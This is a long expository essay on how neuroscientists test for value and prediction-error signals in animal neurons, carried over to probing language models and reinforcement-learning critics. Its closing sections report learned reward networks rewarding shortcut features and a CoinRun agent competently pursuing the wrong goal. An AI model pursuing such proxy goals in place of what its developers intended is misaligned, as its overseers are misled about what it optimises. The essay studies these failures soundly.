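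Finally, the researchers tried to recover the distribution of rewards from the neurons. They treated each cell's reversal point and asymmetry as one statistic of that distribution, then searched for the distribution most compatible with all 40 cells. The result reproduced several peaks of the real distribution, which did not happen when they applied the same procedure to a simulation of classic TD learning. But the 40 cells came from six mice, so the recovered distribution combines data from different animals. The analysis also left out the first 200 milliseconds after the reward, when the neurons responded briefly and positively to every amount.

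These recordings came from earlier work. Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had used the variable-amount data in a 2016 paper, *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*. Averaging across cells, the usual practice, hides the differences between them. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) found similar diversity outside the dopamine system, in single neurons of the monkey anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The differences held across stimulus features.

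### Cells with different time horizons

Dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount later rewards, and this too lets a population carry information that no single cell has. Suppose one cell discounts by a factor of 0.9 per second and another by 0.5. A cue for a reward of 10 in three seconds produces responses of 7.29 and 1.25. A cue for a reward of 8.1 in one second produces 7.29 and 4.05. The first cell responds identically to both cues, but the ratio between the two cells' responses depends only on the delay. Once the delay is known, either response gives the size of the reward.

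Sousa (2024), in *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in mice. Some odours predicted a fixed amount of liquid after different delays, and another predicted a variable amount after three seconds. Sousa fitted a separate discount function to each neuron and found large, repeatable differences between neurons. She could then use 450 milliseconds of the population's response to an odour to decode a joint map of how much reward might come and when. The decoded time correlated with when the mice began to lick in anticipation, which suggests that the animals use similar information.

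The supplement to the published version, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice, 17 of them from one mouse. As in the work of Dabney and colleagues, the decoder had to pool neurons from different animals.

A companion study by teams from Geneva, Harvard and McGill supports the main finding. According to its abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Brain's Reward Center Tracks Not Just What, But When Rewards Arrive*, individual neurons' discount factors correlated across two tasks, so the time horizon seems to be partly a property of the cell. Horizons also vary by brain location. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) found the longest horizons in the lower part of the striatum, the main target of dopamine neurons, and the shortest in its upper,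 outer part. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* (2020) describes two presumed dopamine neurons in monkeys, one best fitted by a discount factor of 0.66 and the other by zero, meaning that the second neuron's activity carried no information about rewards beyond the next one.

But the horizons can change. When Sousa removed the shortest or longest delay partway through a session, the neurons' discount factors shifted. According to the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where she did the work, the diverse population encodes a map of possible outcomes across time and magnitude. Reading that map after such a shift requires new estimates of the discount factors, because the old ones would give the wrong delays.

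### Errors about things other than value

Optimism and time horizon concern how much reward is coming and when, but other experiments test whether dopamine neurons respond to features that don't affect value. For example, if an animal expects one flavour of drink and receives another that it likes equally well, reward equals prediction and the TD error is zero. Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors*, review tests of this kind in rats and humans and conclude that dopamine signals carry more than value. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, argue that groups of these neurons also signal what was unexpected. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found that individual dopamine neurons respond to a mix of reward and behavioural variables, such as movement, and that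 the mix depends on which part of the striatum the neuron projects to.

TD theorists can accommodate much of this without giving up the equation if value is a sum of contributions from different features of a situation and each dopamine neuron receives only some of them. Each neuron computes the error for its own share, and these errors add up to the ordinary prediction error. If a new landmark raises one contribution by 3 and lowers another by 1, one cell signals +3 and another −1, for a total of +2. An observer recording only the second cell would wrongly conclude that the situation had got worse. A swap between equally good flavours could also produce errors in individual cells that cancel in the total.

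This version fits recordings from mice that ran through a virtual maze and earned a reward for turning to the side where they had seen more towers. As the mice ran, different dopamine neurons responded to position, viewing angle or towers on one side, but most responded to the reward at the end, which all the cells receive. The theory's weakness is its flexibility, since almost any response could be the error for some feature. Its more specific prediction is that a cell's response to a tower should depend on what the tower implies about reward. In these mice, towers on the side that already had more made success more likely, and they produced stronger responses than towers on the other side.

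### Prediction or cause

Vijay Namboodiri, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, has proposed a rival model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). Mesa (2026) explains in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* that, under this model, dopamine neurons signal whether a meaningful event is causally related to a recent one. While TD learning works forwards from a cue to the reward that follows, ANCCR also works backwards from the reward, comparing how often the cue came before it with how often the cue comes before a random moment. If a tone precedes 90% of food deliveries but only 30% of random moments, the difference of 0.6 suggests that the tone is a cause.

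TD learning and ANCCR are hard to tell apart in simple experiments like the one with the light and the juice, because the light both predicts the juice and reliably precedes it. A dopamine burst means that the animal's prospects have just improved under TD learning, whereas under ANCCR it means that the animal has found something that helps explain an important event.

Uchida's group has responded with evidence about the circuit in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025). They trained mice by pairing an odour with direct stimulation of dopamine axons in the nucleus accumbens. This replaced the usual water reward and kept other reward pathways out of the experiment. As the mice learned, D1 neurons in the striatum responded more and more to the odour, as a value signal should. When the researchers stimulated D1 neurons directly, dopamine neurons fired a burst and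 then fell silent. A circuit that adds its current input and subtracts a slightly older copy computes a change in value, which is the γV(s′) − V(s) part of the TD error. The relative strength of the burst and the silence could set γ. Untrained mice showed the same responses, so the circuit seems able to compute the difference before any learning.

Mesa quotes Namboodiri as replying that the results do not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also requires a difference between the values of the current and previous states. That seems right, because the experiment gives strong evidence for a subtraction circuit, which both theories need. Uchida himself says that TD learning is only part of how animals learn about reward.

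Other criticisms concern how the theory handles time. To explain the well-timed dip, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the brain keeps a separate signal for each moment after the light, though they acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how. In *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) argue that a fixed set of timers for every possible stimulus could not scale, and propose a model that learns its representation of time. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) argue that learning depends on how much information a cue gives about when the reward will come, rather than on the pairing of cues and rewards.

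### Value cells in the primate amygdala

Dopamine neurons signal changes in value, so other cells must represent the value itself. D1 neurons are one candidate in mice. In monkeys, researchers have looked for value in the amygdala, and their results depend heavily on what they compared value with.

In *A view-based decision mechanism for rewards in the primate amygdala*, Grabenhorst, Ponce-Alvarez and colleagues (2023) recorded 233 neurons while two monkeys looked at two objects in turn and then chose one with an eye movement. An object's value combined a reward probability, which the monkey had to learn from experience, with a reward amount shown on each trial. The activity of 48 neurons (21%) tracked the value of one particular object, while that of 69 (30%) tracked the value of whichever object the monkey was viewing.

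The researchers trained a decoder to read value while the monkey viewed one object, then tested it on the other. The decoder succeeded with the view-based neurons but failed with the object neurons. View-based neurons are therefore much more useful as a general value signal, but an observer would also need to track the monkey's eyes, because the signal changed with each glance when the monkey looked back and forth between two objects on the screen. A high reading means that the object in view is valuable, but it is weak evidence about the monkey's overall prospects.

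*Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes* (Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza, 2025) examined the components of value separately. Two monkeys saw a cue for the probability of a reward and then a cue for its size, with no choice to make. Of 483 neurons, 148 (31%) coded probability, 121 (25%) coded size and 99 (20%) coded risk, meaning how variable the reward was. Only 30 (6%) coded expected value, the product of probability and size, which is no more than expected by chance. These shares probably overstate how common such neurons are, because the researchers mostly kept neurons that seemed to respond to some part of the task.

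The difference between 30% and 6% is probably due to the analysis as well as the task. The 2025 analysis tested probability, reward size and risk as alternatives to expected value in explaining each neuron's activity. A neuron that responds only to size will look like a value neuron if size is not among the alternatives, because larger rewards are usually worth more.

Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza could still recover expected value from the population by multiplying the average response of the probability neurons by that of the size neurons. The product closely followed the true expected value and the monkeys' choices in a separate task. This shows that the population carries the information needed to compute expected value, but the researchers did the multiplication. Adding the two signals would not be enough. On a scale from 0 to 1, a 25% chance of a reward of 0.9 has a larger sum than a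 75% chance of 0.35 (1.15 against 1.10), but a smaller expected value (0.23 against 0.26).

A decoder trained directly on the population also distinguished high from low expected value better than chance, although less accurately than it distinguished large from small rewards. Its success depended largely on neurons that coded reward size. Someone who saw only the decoder's score could easily mistake a readout of reward size for a readout of value.

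### Does choosing require a value signal?

The best-known evidence for value neurons in primates comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad offered monkeys choices between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B, the experimenter can count each drop of A as worth three of B and express every offer on one scale. Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, others tracked the value of the chosen juice on a scale common to both juices, and others tracked only which juice the monkey chose. The value signals did not depend on where the offers appeared or which movement the monkey made.

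In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021), Hayden and Niv dispute the usual interpretation. They accept that the activity of many neurons varies with value as experimenters estimate it, but they doubt that the brain, by default, computes value on a common scale and uses it to choose. An animal could instead learn directly which action to take in each situation, or follow simple rules for comparing options. Its choices would still look as if it were maximising value, and an experimenter could still calculate values from them. In reinforcement learning terms, such an animal would be an actor that has learned to act well without consulting a critic.

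The monkeys' choices cannot show whether they compare goods on a common value scale, because learned responses could produce the same choices. The recordings are strong evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex carries information about value, but to show that the animal uses a common scale, researchers would have to change the signal and find that choices shift as the scale predicts. Hayden and Niv's argument is strongest for habits and familiar choices, which a learned response could explain, and less convincing for new combinations of goods, which an animal has had no chance to learn about directly.

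### Calibrating the reading

Averaging a few dozen dopamine neurons works well for coarse questions, such as whether an outcome was better or worse than a mouse expected, because optimistic and pessimistic cells largely balance out. An average can also reveal a response that is not significant in most single cells. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024), only 13 of 44 neurons in rats responded significantly to unexpected rewards and only 7 to missing ones, but the firing of the group as a whole shifted in the predicted direction in both cases.

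A single cell is much harder to interpret. If its firing drops when a reward arrives, the reward may have been smaller than expected, or the cell may be an optimistic one. The cell may also respond in the opposite direction. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* (2023) found dopamine neurons in rats that fire more when an expected reward fails to come and less when an unexpected one arrives.

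An observer who wants to learn more than the average needs to know each cell's sign, reversal point and discount factor. Dabney et al. and Sousa measured reversal points and discount factors by giving animals rewards of known size after known delays. This works for drops of water but is much harder when the observer does not already know what the animal finds rewarding.

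## Telling a value signal from what accompanies it

Many things correlate with value and can be mistaken for it. In the experiments above, these could include reward size, the pitch of a tone and trembling. The same problem arises with probes of language models. Easy questions tend to be short, for example, so a probe that detects only length may still predict success better than chance.

A value readout therefore has to meet four demands, and each needs its own test.

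| Demand | Test |
|---|---|
| It predicts value in new cases | Fit it in some situations and try it in others of a different kind |
| Salience, stimulus identity, movement or slow drift does not explain it | Vary value and the rival separately, or see how well the readout does on data that keep the rival but not the value |
| It follows value when value changes | Make the same stimulus better or worse |
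| The system uses it | Change the signal and check that behaviour shifts as value predicts |

### Threats as well as rewards

An experiment that offers only rewards can't distinguish value from salience, because a larger reward is both better and more important. Adding threats separates the two. Suppose four pictures are worth 1, 3, −1 and −3 to a monkey, and the salience of each is the same number without its sign. Value and salience are then perfectly correlated across the two rewards, but their correlation across all four pictures is zero.

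Marvin Leathers and Carl Olson applied this test to the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex where earlier studies had found neurons that seemed to track the value of an action. Their monkeys chose between pictures that signaled a large or small reward or penalty. Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2012 that LIP neurons responded strongly to both very good and very bad objects. *Representation of Value and Salience in the Primate Brain* (Leathers, 2015) compared LIP neurons with amygdala neurons. Both groups fired more for a larger reward, so a test with rewards alone would have suggested that both regions code value. For a larger penalty, however, LIP neurons fired more and amygdala neurons fired less.

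Newsome and colleagues disputed the LIP result. According to the review *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* (2014), they objected that Leathers and Olson had not reproduced the sustained activity seen in earlier LIP experiments and might have recorded a different set of neurons. Leathers and Olson replied that nobody had questioned the main finding, the stronger response to larger penalties.

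In a second experiment, Leathers made the pictures look almost identical, so that a valuable one could not draw the monkeys' attention automatically, although they could still choose well. The early response to reward disappeared in LIP, leaving only a weak later response, but it remained in the amygdala. This is good evidence that the early LIP signal is salience, but it does not show whether LIP carries some value late in a decision.

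### One food and one shock

Adding one threat to an experiment with one reward is not enough to tell a value signal from what accompanies it. In *Valence and salience encoding in the central amygdala*, Kong, Ancell and colleagues (2025) filmed inhibitory cells in ten mice. The mice learned over ten days that one tone preceded a food pellet, and in a single session that another tone preceded a foot shock. The researchers tracked 303 cells through both kinds of training.

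They classed a cell as coding salience if food and shock changed its activity in the same direction, and as coding valence if the two had opposite effects or only one had an effect. By this definition, 198 cells (65%) coded valence and 46 (15%) coded salience. But 157 of the 198 valence cells responded to only one of the two outcomes.

The journal's reviewers objected that such cells might be responding to something else, since food and shock act on different senses and lead to different movements. The mice also had 200 food trials and only 10 shocks. The study had no neutral cue and no second reward or threat, and it did not vary how good or bad the outcomes were. One reviewer added that the definitions are unfalsifiable because they count every cell that responds to anything as coding either valence or salience.

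The published counts show how serious this last problem is. Of the 303 cells, food excited 112 and inhibited 85, while shock excited 95 and inhibited 39. If responses to food and shock were independent, we would expect about 14 cells (112 × 39 / 303) to be excited by food and inhibited by shock, and about 27 to show the reverse pattern. Expected counts for the other categories can be calculated the same way.

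| Response to food and shock | Expected if the two are unrelated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions ("valence") | 41 | 41 |
| Only one of them ("valence") | 157 | 157 |
| Same direction ("salience") | 46 | 46 |
| Neither | 59 | 59 |

A region with no valence code, in which each cell responded to food or not and to shock or not by chance, would also have produced the figure of 65%. The central amygdala may still have valence cells, but this classification can't detect them.

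Kong and colleagues argued to reviewers that earlier studies had used the same definitions and that nobody can match a reward and a threat perfectly within one sense, since even sweet and bitter tastes act on different receptors. They conceded that calling a cell a valence cell is less straightforward when it responds to only one outcome. The tones allow a fairer comparison because both are sounds, but only 19% of the cells distinguished between them, and the few that responded to both tones did so in the same direction.

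A better design gives each outcome several unrelated cues. In *Transformation of valence signaling in a mouse striatopallidal circuit* (2024), mice smelled six odours, three from each of two chemical families. One odour from each family predicted sugar water, one a puff of air and one nothing. If a population of neurons codes valence, its responses to the two sugar odours should be more alike than its responses to a sugar odour and an air-puff odour from the same family. If it codes chemical identity, the opposite should hold. The odours that predict nothing help to rule out salience, because sugar and air puffs should both make an odour more important than one that predicts nothing.

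### Neurons that only drift

The reviewers praised Kong and colleagues' statistics, which guard against a different error. Calcium signals change gradually, so neighbouring moments in a film are not independent evidence. Kong and colleagues therefore shifted recordings by random amounts of time to see how often unrelated activity would look like a response.

The same error can occur over a whole session. Firing rates drift as an animal gets tired, bored or full, and value drifts as it learns. Two slowly changing quantities often correlate even when they are unrelated. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that this could explain many reports of action-value neurons in the striatum, meaning neurons that track the reward expected from a particular action.

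They simulated a learner that chose between two actions whose chances of reward changed from one block of trials to the next. Then they applied the standard analysis, which estimates the two action values from the learner's choices and rewards. It counts a neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing correlates significantly with exactly one of those values. The analysis identified 42% of the simulated neurons that followed an action value. It also classed as action-value neurons 42% of those whose firing rates wandered at random and had no connection to the task.

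Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also paired the simulated learner's action values with real recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. The analysis gave similar results, finding "action-value neurons" in 36% of the motor cortex cases and 23% of the auditory cortex cases.

A standard approximation shows why. Take two unrelated series of n trials, and let a and b be the correlation between neighbouring trials in each. The correlation between the two series is zero on average, but in any one session its typical size is

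√[(1 + ab) / ((1 − ab)n)]

With 200 independent trials, a and b are zero and the typical size of a chance correlation is 0.07, so anything beyond about 0.14 counts as significant. If a and b are both 0.95, the typical size is 0.31, and most pairs of unrelated series would pass the same test. Collecting more trials does not help, because the significance threshold and the chance correlations shrink at the same rate.

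The remedy is a permutation test. The researcher correlates a neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from many sessions recorded on other days. Those other sessions contain the same kind of slow change but can't have influenced the neuron. A neuron passes only if its own session gives a stronger correlation than, say, 95% of the others. In the simulations, the randomly drifting neurons passed no more often than expected by chance, and 29% of the true action-value neurons still passed. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied a stricter version to 214 neurons from the basal ganglia of rats, the share classified as coding action value fell from 32% to 3.6%.

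They also found a problem that the permutation test does not solve. They simulated a learner that adjusts its probability of choosing each action directly, without computing any values. Hayden and Niv suggest that many animal choices could work this way, with an actor but no critic. The standard analysis still classed 38% of the neurons that coded the choice probability as action-value neurons. The choice probability rises with one action's estimated value and falls with the other's, and noise often hides one of the two correlations, so the neuron appears to track the value of a single action.

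The sum of the two action values, Q₁ + Q₂, separates these cases. Its covariance with the difference, Q₁ − Q₂, is

Var(Q₁) − Var(Q₂)

which is zero if the two values vary equally. A neuron that follows choice probability depends on the difference, so it should not track the sum. A neuron that follows one action value should track both. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an experiment that mixed the reward probabilities randomly from trial to trial, which also removes the drift problem, and required each neuron to track both quantities. This let through 32% of the action-value neurons, 5% of the choice-probability neurons and 0.2% of the drifting ones.

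In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed their recordings from rats because their earlier findings were in doubt. They applied four tests for drift, including the permutation test and two that scrambled the timing of each neuron's fluctuations while keeping their size and speed. Action-value signals passed the scrambling tests in every region they examined except the dorsolateral striatum. Fewer neurons passed the permutation test, though still more than expected by chance in several regions.

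Shin and colleagues argue that the permutation test can be too strict. Their sessions all had four blocks of about 40 trials, and the better side switched at the start of every block. Action values from different days therefore rose and fell at similar times, so a true value neuron would also correlate with action values from the wrong session. This objection is fair, and it means the size of the drop in a permutation test depends partly on how alike the sessions are. But their results also confirm that neurons rarely track action value alone. In any region, at most 23% of the action-value neurons did so without also tracking the sum or difference of the two action values. The striatum probably carries information about action value, but the label "action-value neuron" is not very reliable for any single neuron.

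### New cases and changed values

*Representations of stimulus meaning in the hippocampus* (Biane, Ladow and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the ventral hippocampus represents valence. Many researchers expected it to, because damaging or stimulating this region changes how animals respond to threats and rewards. The paper's six experiments used several good and several bad stimuli, which Kong and colleagues' study did not.

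In one study, thirsty male mice received sugar water, the smell of a female, mild tail shocks and the smell of a coyote. About 40% of the responsive neurons responded to more than one of these, and 78% of that group responded to both good and bad stimuli. Unrelated responses would produce roughly the same share, since four of the six possible pairs of stimuli mix good and bad.

The researchers then trained a linear decoder to tell sugar from shock and tested it on the two smells. If the region had a general code for good and bad, the decoder should have told the female's smell from the coyote's, but it did no better than chance. More flexible decoders also failed, so the signal was probably not in the kind of product cell that a linear decoder can't read. A failed decoder is weak evidence on its own, because the recordings might have been too noisy. But the same procedure could separate smells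 from other stimuli, so it could find a general category when there was one.

Another experiment shows how different the new cases have to be from the training cases. Biane and colleagues gave mice vanilla milk, chocolate milk, bitter quinine and very salty water, which also activates bitter-sensing cells. The neural population responded similarly to the two sweet liquids, and similarly to the two bitter ones. A decoder trained on vanilla and quinine would therefore also separate chocolate from salt, but by detecting taste rather than valence. When the stimuli included a pleasant and an unpleasant smell, valence decoding fell to chance. In a separate test with four distinct tastes, two good and two bad, valence decoding was 54.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, and the researchers suspect that mouth movements account for some of that accuracy.

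To test whether the signal follows value, the researchers let mice drink vanilla milk, which they loved, and then gave them an injection that made them feel sick. Afterwards the mice hardly touched the milk. If the hippocampus coded valence, its response to the milk should have become more like its response to very salty water, which mice dislike. Instead, the two responses became easier to tell apart. A decoder trained before the injection still recognised the milk afterwards, so it had been reading the milk's identity. In the amygdala, by contrast, Zhang and Li's decoders lost accuracy when the outcomes of two tones were swapped.

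Some evidence conflicts with this. *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams* (2022) describes partly separate groups of ventral hippocampal cells for good and bad experiences, with different gene activity. Biane and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind compared stimuli that differed in sensory features as well as valence. The 2022 study also found that the connections from these cells could switch between driving approach and avoidance, which would be odd if each group had a fixed valence. A 2026 review, *Emotional shaping of spatial encoding along the dorsal ventral axis*, treats the stable response to devalued milk as a challenge to the view that this region mainly codes valence.

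### Approach and avoidance without valence

A brain region can change whether an animal approaches or retreats without containing a readable valence signal. Mohanta and Tye (2025), in *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence*, a commentary on Biane and colleagues' work, argue that this should be common. If a mouse had separate pathways from each of ten dangerous smells to the muscles for retreating, and from each of ten attractive smells to the muscles for approaching, it would behave sensibly towards all twenty, but no signal in these pathways would mean "good" or "bad". They cite the cortical amygdala as a real example. Activating its cells with light strongly affects approach and avoidance, but its activity distinguishes between smells without grouping them by valence.

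Direct pathways are fast and reliable, and they let an animal revise its response to one stimulus without affecting the others. A shared valence signal is more useful for generalising, as when someone who has survived a lion attack is wary of tigers. Mohanta and Tye predict that most of the brain tissue involved in responding to good and bad things uses direct pathways, but so far the evidence for this comes from a few regions.

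If stimulating certain cells makes an animal approach something, researchers cannot infer from this alone that the cells represent value. A system may also pursue some outcomes and avoid others very consistently without having a readable value signal.

### The same tests in neural networks

Probing neural networks can lead to the same mistakes. AI researchers have developed several controls, most of which have a counterpart in the neuroscience above.

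The best-known early check on probes is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes for grammar rather than value. They gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent random labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. Hewitt and Liang found that some popular probes, especially the more flexible ones, had low selectivity.

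For value, a researcher could assign a random success rate to each type of problem and train a probe to predict it. If the probe's predictions reach a correlation of 0.80 when it is trained on the true success rates and 0.75 when it is trained on the random ones, it may be doing little more than recognising the type of problem. High selectivity, meaning a large gap between the two correlations, suggests that the probe isn't just memorising, but it can't show which quantity the probe reads. A probe that reads the difficulty of a question could be just as selective as one that reads the model's chance of success.

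Shuffling labels is a simpler check. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the examples, trains the probe again and tests it on held-out examples, where its score should fall to chance. If it doesn't, something has leaked between the training and test sets, such as copies of the same prompt. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to length and topic as well as to value, so a probe that reads only length will also pass.

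Shuffling can also go wrong in the way that misled the studies of the striatum. While a model writes a long answer, its activations and its chance of success both change gradually, so neighbouring tokens are not independent examples. Shuffling individual tokens destroys this gradual change and makes chance scores look lower than they are, so almost any probe of a drifting signal will seem significant. A better control pairs all the activations from one answer with the success estimates from a different answer. Shin and colleagues' objection applies to this control too. If the chance of success usually rises towards the end of an answer, the mismatched pairs will also correlate, and the test will be too strict.

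Testing on held-out topics is the counterpart of Biane and colleagues' test on new stimuli. For example, a probe fitted to mathematics problems could be tested on programming tasks or history questions. If it still works, that rules out many explanations specific to one topic, but not those that apply across topics, such as prompt length or a hesitant tone. A failure is ambiguous, because the model might represent value differently in each topic.

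A text-only baseline tries to predict the same labels from the text alone, using prompt length, word choice or a separate language model. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has computed a value. The model may still have computed one, since its estimate has to come from the text it has read, and a good enough reader could make the same forecast. Even if the probe does better, the activations may just contain a better summary of the text. Comparing two models on problems that only one of them solves helps separate a model's estimate of its own prospects from general difficulty. The text is identical, so only a readout of the model's own prospects should differ between them.

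None of these controls tests whether the model uses the signal. For that, researchers remove it. If w is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they replace the activations h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

In the earlier example, w = (0.6, 0.8), h = (3, 1) and the reading is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times w from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a reading of zero along w.

Removing anything from a network may damage it, so the researcher also needs matched controls, such as other directions along which the activations vary about as much, or other neurons that are about as active. Suppose removing the value direction lowers a model's accuracy by 12 percentage points, and removing a matched direction lowers it by 11. Nearly all of the damage is then unrelated to value. If removing the matched direction lowers accuracy by only 1 point, the model clearly uses the value direction, but it may do so because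 that direction also carries something else, as a mixed neuron does. If removing the value direction changes nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the signal.

The kind of change in behavior is more informative than its size. Lowering a real estimate of success should make a model give up on an approach sooner or check its work more often, while general damage should make it worse at everything. But by Mohanta and Tye's argument, a direction that makes a model give up when researchers shift activations along it could trigger giving up directly, with no estimate of success behind it. To tell the two apart, researchers would also have to show that the reading along that direction changes with the model's chances of success in situations the probe wasn't trained on.

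## Value estimates inside reinforcement learning agents

Researchers can read a critic's value estimate directly, but what it depends on is less obvious. A critic can predict reward accurately throughout training by relying on something that only correlates with reward, much as a cell that responds to a tone can be mistaken for one that encodes valence. The actor is a harder case, since nothing in its training requires it to estimate value.

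### Editing a game state and reading the critic

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examines the critic of an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and has to eat, drink and sleep. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 whenever its health rises or falls. The researchers trained the agent with PPO, saved a version after 10 billion steps, and recorded 10,000 games.

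They then took states from these games, changed only one feature, and compared the critic's estimates. For each kind of edit, they decided in advance which version should have the highest value. For example, the agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe, so a state with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe should have a higher value than the same state with either one missing.

| What the researchers changed | Expected result | How often the critic agreed |
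|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | Highest value with both | 95.6% |
| Iron ore and stone pickaxe | Highest value with both | 87.7% |
| Ripeness of a plant | Ripe above unripe | 99.3% |
| Visible water | Adds most when health and water reserves are low | 82.3% |
| Visible cow | Adds most when health and food reserves are low | 83.2% |
| Whole inventory | A late-game inventory lowers value | 89.1% |

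A critic that ranked the four diamond states at random would put the right one first 25% of the time. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has learned when a diamond is collectable, but the ranking alone doesn't establish this. A critic that added 1 for a diamond and 1 for a pickaxe would score the four states 2, 1, 1 and 0, so it would always rank the right one first without connecting the pickaxe to the diamond. The water test is more convincing because it compares differences. An additive critic would raise its estimate by the same amount for visible water whether or not the agent was thirsty. In 98.5% of weak agents' states, the real critic raised its estimate more when water reserves were empty than when they were full.

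The critic also relies on the agent's inventory. Its value estimate starts high and falls close to zero as the agent completes achievements, because each one gives a reward only once. The agent has no memory, so the critic has to estimate progress from what is visible, and a full inventory is a good sign of progress. The estimate fell when the researchers gave early scenes a late-game inventory and rose when they gave late scenes an early-game one.

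This shortcut can hide other things the critic has learned. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, but adding the pickaxe to a scene with stone typically lowers the critic's estimate. The lower estimate may be correct, since an agent that holds a pickaxe has usually already earned the reward for making one. An observer can't tell from a falling estimate alone whether the agent is in danger or has just collected most of the available reward.

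The critic's estimate helps explain why the agent killed itself by walking into lava in 69% of the games. Dying carried no penalty, so its value was zero. Late in a game, little reward remains except from changes in health, which tend to be negative overall because later gains are discounted. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, losing 0.1 now and regaining it 20 steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰, or about −0.02. Value estimates normally have no neutral point, but here zero serves as one because the agent can end the game. The critic's estimate was below zero in 71.8% of the states just before the agent entered the lava. Naderi and colleagues call such states "depressed", although the arithmetic explains the behavior without any emotion. When they trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often.

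All these results come from one trained agent. The diamond, iron and plant tests used only states just before a success, where the critic's estimates are probably most reliable.

### Rewards that are right for the wrong reason

A critic learns from rewards, which in many applications come from another neural network. Developers who can't write a formula for what they want can train a network to predict the reward from examples. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) is an early study of what such networks compute.

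In one of their games, an agent moves around a small grid towards a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. It earns 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The reward network received one image from before each move and one from after. The correct rule is to find the goal in the first image, then check whether the agent covers that spot in the second. But when the researchers measured how strongly each pixel affected the output, they found that the first image had little effect. They suspected that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible in the second image and 1 if not. Because the agent hides the goal by standing on it, the two rules agree on every move in this game.

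Michaud and colleagues confirmed the suspicion with handmade images. When they deleted the goal, the network output about 1, as if the agent had reached it. When they added a second goal, it output about 0, even though the agent was standing on the first. With many goals, it output a large negative number.

The wrong rule still trained a good agent in a new game with two goals. The output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Only differences between rewards affected what the agent learned, as in the choice formula that Xu and colleagues cite. A reward reading may therefore change a lot without affecting behavior, but even a small change can alter behavior completely if it swaps the best and second-best outcomes. The learned rule would fail badly if the game contained an object that deleted the goals, because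 the network would reward the agent for touching it.

Another reward network, for the Atari game Seaquest, relied mainly on the score display. A similar network for Breakout relied on the ball, because that game's displayed score changes one step too late to be useful. Both networks still learned shortcuts, even though they were trained on the games' true rewards, which are free of human judges' errors and biases. Testing them only on ordinary play would have given a developer little reason for concern.

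### The coin and the wall

The critic and the actor in one agent can also learn different shortcuts. The classic example comes from CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike those it was trained on.

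The critic had not learned to value the coin either. The researchers averaged its estimates over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, though the coin may still have had some influence.

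So far, the actor and the critic seem to agree, since the actor goes to the end of the level and the critic scores that place highly. To test whether they do, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor heading for the highest estimate should have stopped there or returned after passing through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

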